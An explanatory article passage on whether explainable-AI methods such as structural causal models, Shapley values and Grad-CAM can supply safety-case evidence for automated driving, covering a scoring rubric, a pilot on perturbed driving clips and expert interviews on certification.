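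Regulators are still working out what evidence should count. A guidance document on evidence for both texts is in preparation, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety-case provisions on the agenda for a working group meeting in The Hague in December 2026. The UN's separate AI group has drafted a catalogue of 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and changes in the data over time. The original proposal for that group, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, notes that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

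### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, tried to determine which explanation methods can supply the evidence in these documents. They took clauses from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and ISO 26262, and turned them into 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life:

- hazard identification (4 criteria)
- safety requirements (2)
- data management (3)
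- model development (1)
- verification (2)
- runtime monitoring (3)
- incident investigation (4)

The criteria for hazard identification include an output that contains "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour", the size of an effect, control for confounders and a list of triggering conditions. Those for incident investigation include locating the fault and distinguishing its root cause from its symptoms.

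The researchers judged each method by its type of output, not by how well it works in practice. A Shapley ranking fails the criterion on causal paths because it contains no arrows from causes to effects. A structural causal model passes by definition because it is a graph with such arrows and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. A counterfactual partly passes because it covers one path at a time.

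| Method | Output | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Graph of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from a cause to its effects | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Changed input with a different outcome | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley values | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Reasons written by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
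| Grad-CAM | Heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, the researchers gave 2 points for a satisfied criterion, 1 for a partly satisfied one and 0 for a failure. If C is the best score of the two causal methods (the first two rows), N the best score of the other four and k the number of criteria, the gap is

Δ = (C − N) / 2k.

In hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. The gap was 50 per cent in both incident investigation and data management. The researchers call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30 per cent, which means at these three stages.

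Causal methods had no advantage at the other four. Shapley values are admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM only for verification. In runtime monitoring, written reasons and structural causal models tied at 4 out of 6 points.

Developers rarely use the methods that did best. Priyadershi and colleagues found no structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage in two reviews of explainable AI for driving. Shapley values were the most common method in one of the reviews, which covers 84 papers.

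### What "causal" means in a standard

These results depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues define "causal". They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes association from intervention. An association is described by E[Y | X = x], the average outcome Y when a condition X happens to have the value x. The effect of an intervention is described by E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome when somebody sets X to x.

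A feature can be associated with a detector's failures without causing them. For example, a detector might miss more people in dark coats only because they happen to stand farther away. Giving everyone a light coat would then not change how many people the detector misses, but a ranking based on association could still put coat colour first.

Engineers also use "causal" more loosely, to mean a well-reasoned account of how something went wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and say other readings would give criteria that favour particular methods less. Under the looser reading, an engineer could write out the chain for the woman in the low sun and test each step, for example by rendering the same scene with the sun higher. The safety analysis would then contain a directed chain even though no single method produced it.

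That reading seems closer to the clauses the researchers quote, which require the analysis to identify errors, faults and insufficiencies but do not require one explanation method to output the whole chain. The criterion on confounders is an even freer interpretation, since it generalises from an advantage that ISO/PAS 8800 lists for Bayesian networks. A causal graph can be expected to satisfy this criterion because it is based on the strengths of causal graphs.

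The researchers also scored all the methods themselves. Their three verdicts would stay the same if any single rating changed by one step, such as from "satisfied" to "partly satisfied". Two such changes could reduce the gap for data management to 17 per cent, well below their threshold. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring and promise to downgrade any contested verdict.

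### The pilot on 1,996 clips

Priyadershi and colleagues then piloted three of the six methods on an NVIDIA driving model that plans a path from camera images and writes short reasons for it. They altered 1,996 real driving clips with seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths, producing 39 versions of each clip. They measured how far each disturbance moved the planned path, so the pilot concerns driving decisions rather than missed objects.

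A program built the structural causal model by testing which variables remained related after it accounted for others, and drawing arrows accordingly. The researchers repeated this on ten splits of the data. For comparison, they measured the difference between the original and altered clips.

| Disturbance | In the causal model (strict test) | In the causal model (looser tests) | Before-and-after comparison |
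|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darkness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motion blur | No | No | Yes |
| Rain | No | No | Yes |
| Covered sensor | No | No | Yes |

The strict test uses a significance level of 0.01, and the looser ones use 0.05 and 0.10. The researchers attribute the missing arrows to the statistical test, which worked poorly on variables that are zero in at least 92 per cent of the rows. An engineer who trusted the graph would conclude that rain does not affect the planned path and might leave rain off the list of triggering conditions.

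The before-and-after comparison is stronger causal evidence than Priyadershi and colleagues suggest. They call it correlational, but they altered the clips themselves and compared them with the originals, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense, at least on the images, and directly measures the size of the effect. A developer with a simulator or an image editor may get some of the causal evidence from an experiment like this, without fitting a causal model. A causal graph would be more useful for recorded drives, where the developer can't control the weather.

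The other methods had problems too. To calculate Shapley values, the researchers used a second model that predicted how far the path would move, but it explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. The written reasons changed in 48.4 per cent of the altered cases with large path changes, so an alarm based on changes in the reasons would miss about half of those cases.

In one case, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when extra brightness moved its planned path by 32 metres. Brightness came only eighth in the Shapley ranking, and the causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a downstream symptom. The written reasons did not change, but the researchers had chosen the case partly for that reason.

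They also tested whether a program could learn to identify the disturbance from its later effects, as an accident investigator would have to. It was right 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for always naming the most common disturbance. The rubric lists incident investigation among the stages that require causal methods.

Priyadershi and colleagues conclude from the pilot that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient, since a causal graph with wrong arrows still gets full marks. They also concede that correlational methods can outperform a weak causal model at screening (finding possible triggers and deciding what to investigate first). The Shapley ranking put the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 per cent of cases where the path moved but the written reasons did not change.

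This concession weakens the rubric in practice. A developer who followed the rubric strictly would drop the Shapley ranking from hazard identification and rely on a graph that omits rain. It would be safer to use the ranking to suggest triggers, test each one by experiment, and put the results in the safety case.

### Evidence that a certifier can check

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in early 2024, all from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification because the methods are not robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, thought explanations could provide a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

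Several of the interviewed experts had found errors in networks with these explanation methods. They also reported unstable results and explanations that the intended readers could not understand. Many practitioners choose Shapley values because the software is free and easy to use, even though they doubt its reliability. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is.

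Two of the experts said that certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form that a standard requires, and assume that the content is correct. But an explanation method can produce false evidence without anyone intending to deceive. Priyadershi and colleagues' rubric has the same problem. A certifier who checked only the type of output would accept the causal graph that omits rain. To catch the omission, the certifier would have to repeat the analysis or compare it with an experiment.

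Another expert pointed out that conventional testing relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that a result for one input holds for a class of similar inputs. This is hard to justify for neural networks because nobody knows which inputs the network treats as similar. A causal graph whose variables are words such as "rain" and "fog" has the same weakness, since drizzle on a dirty lens and a cloudburst at night both count as "rain" but may affect the network differently.

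Explanations may be more useful for checking the tests themselves. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) summarises a European Commission workshop held in March 2022. They wrote that no scientifically sound method yet existed for auditing the decisions AI systems make while driving. But experts at the workshop suggested that explanations could help verify whether a car passed a difficult test because it recognised the situation or because of something artificial in the test.

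Suppose a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian on a test track, and a heatmap highlights the metal stand holding it up. The heatmap doesn't prove that the detector relied on the stand, but the testers can check by hiding the stand and running the test again.
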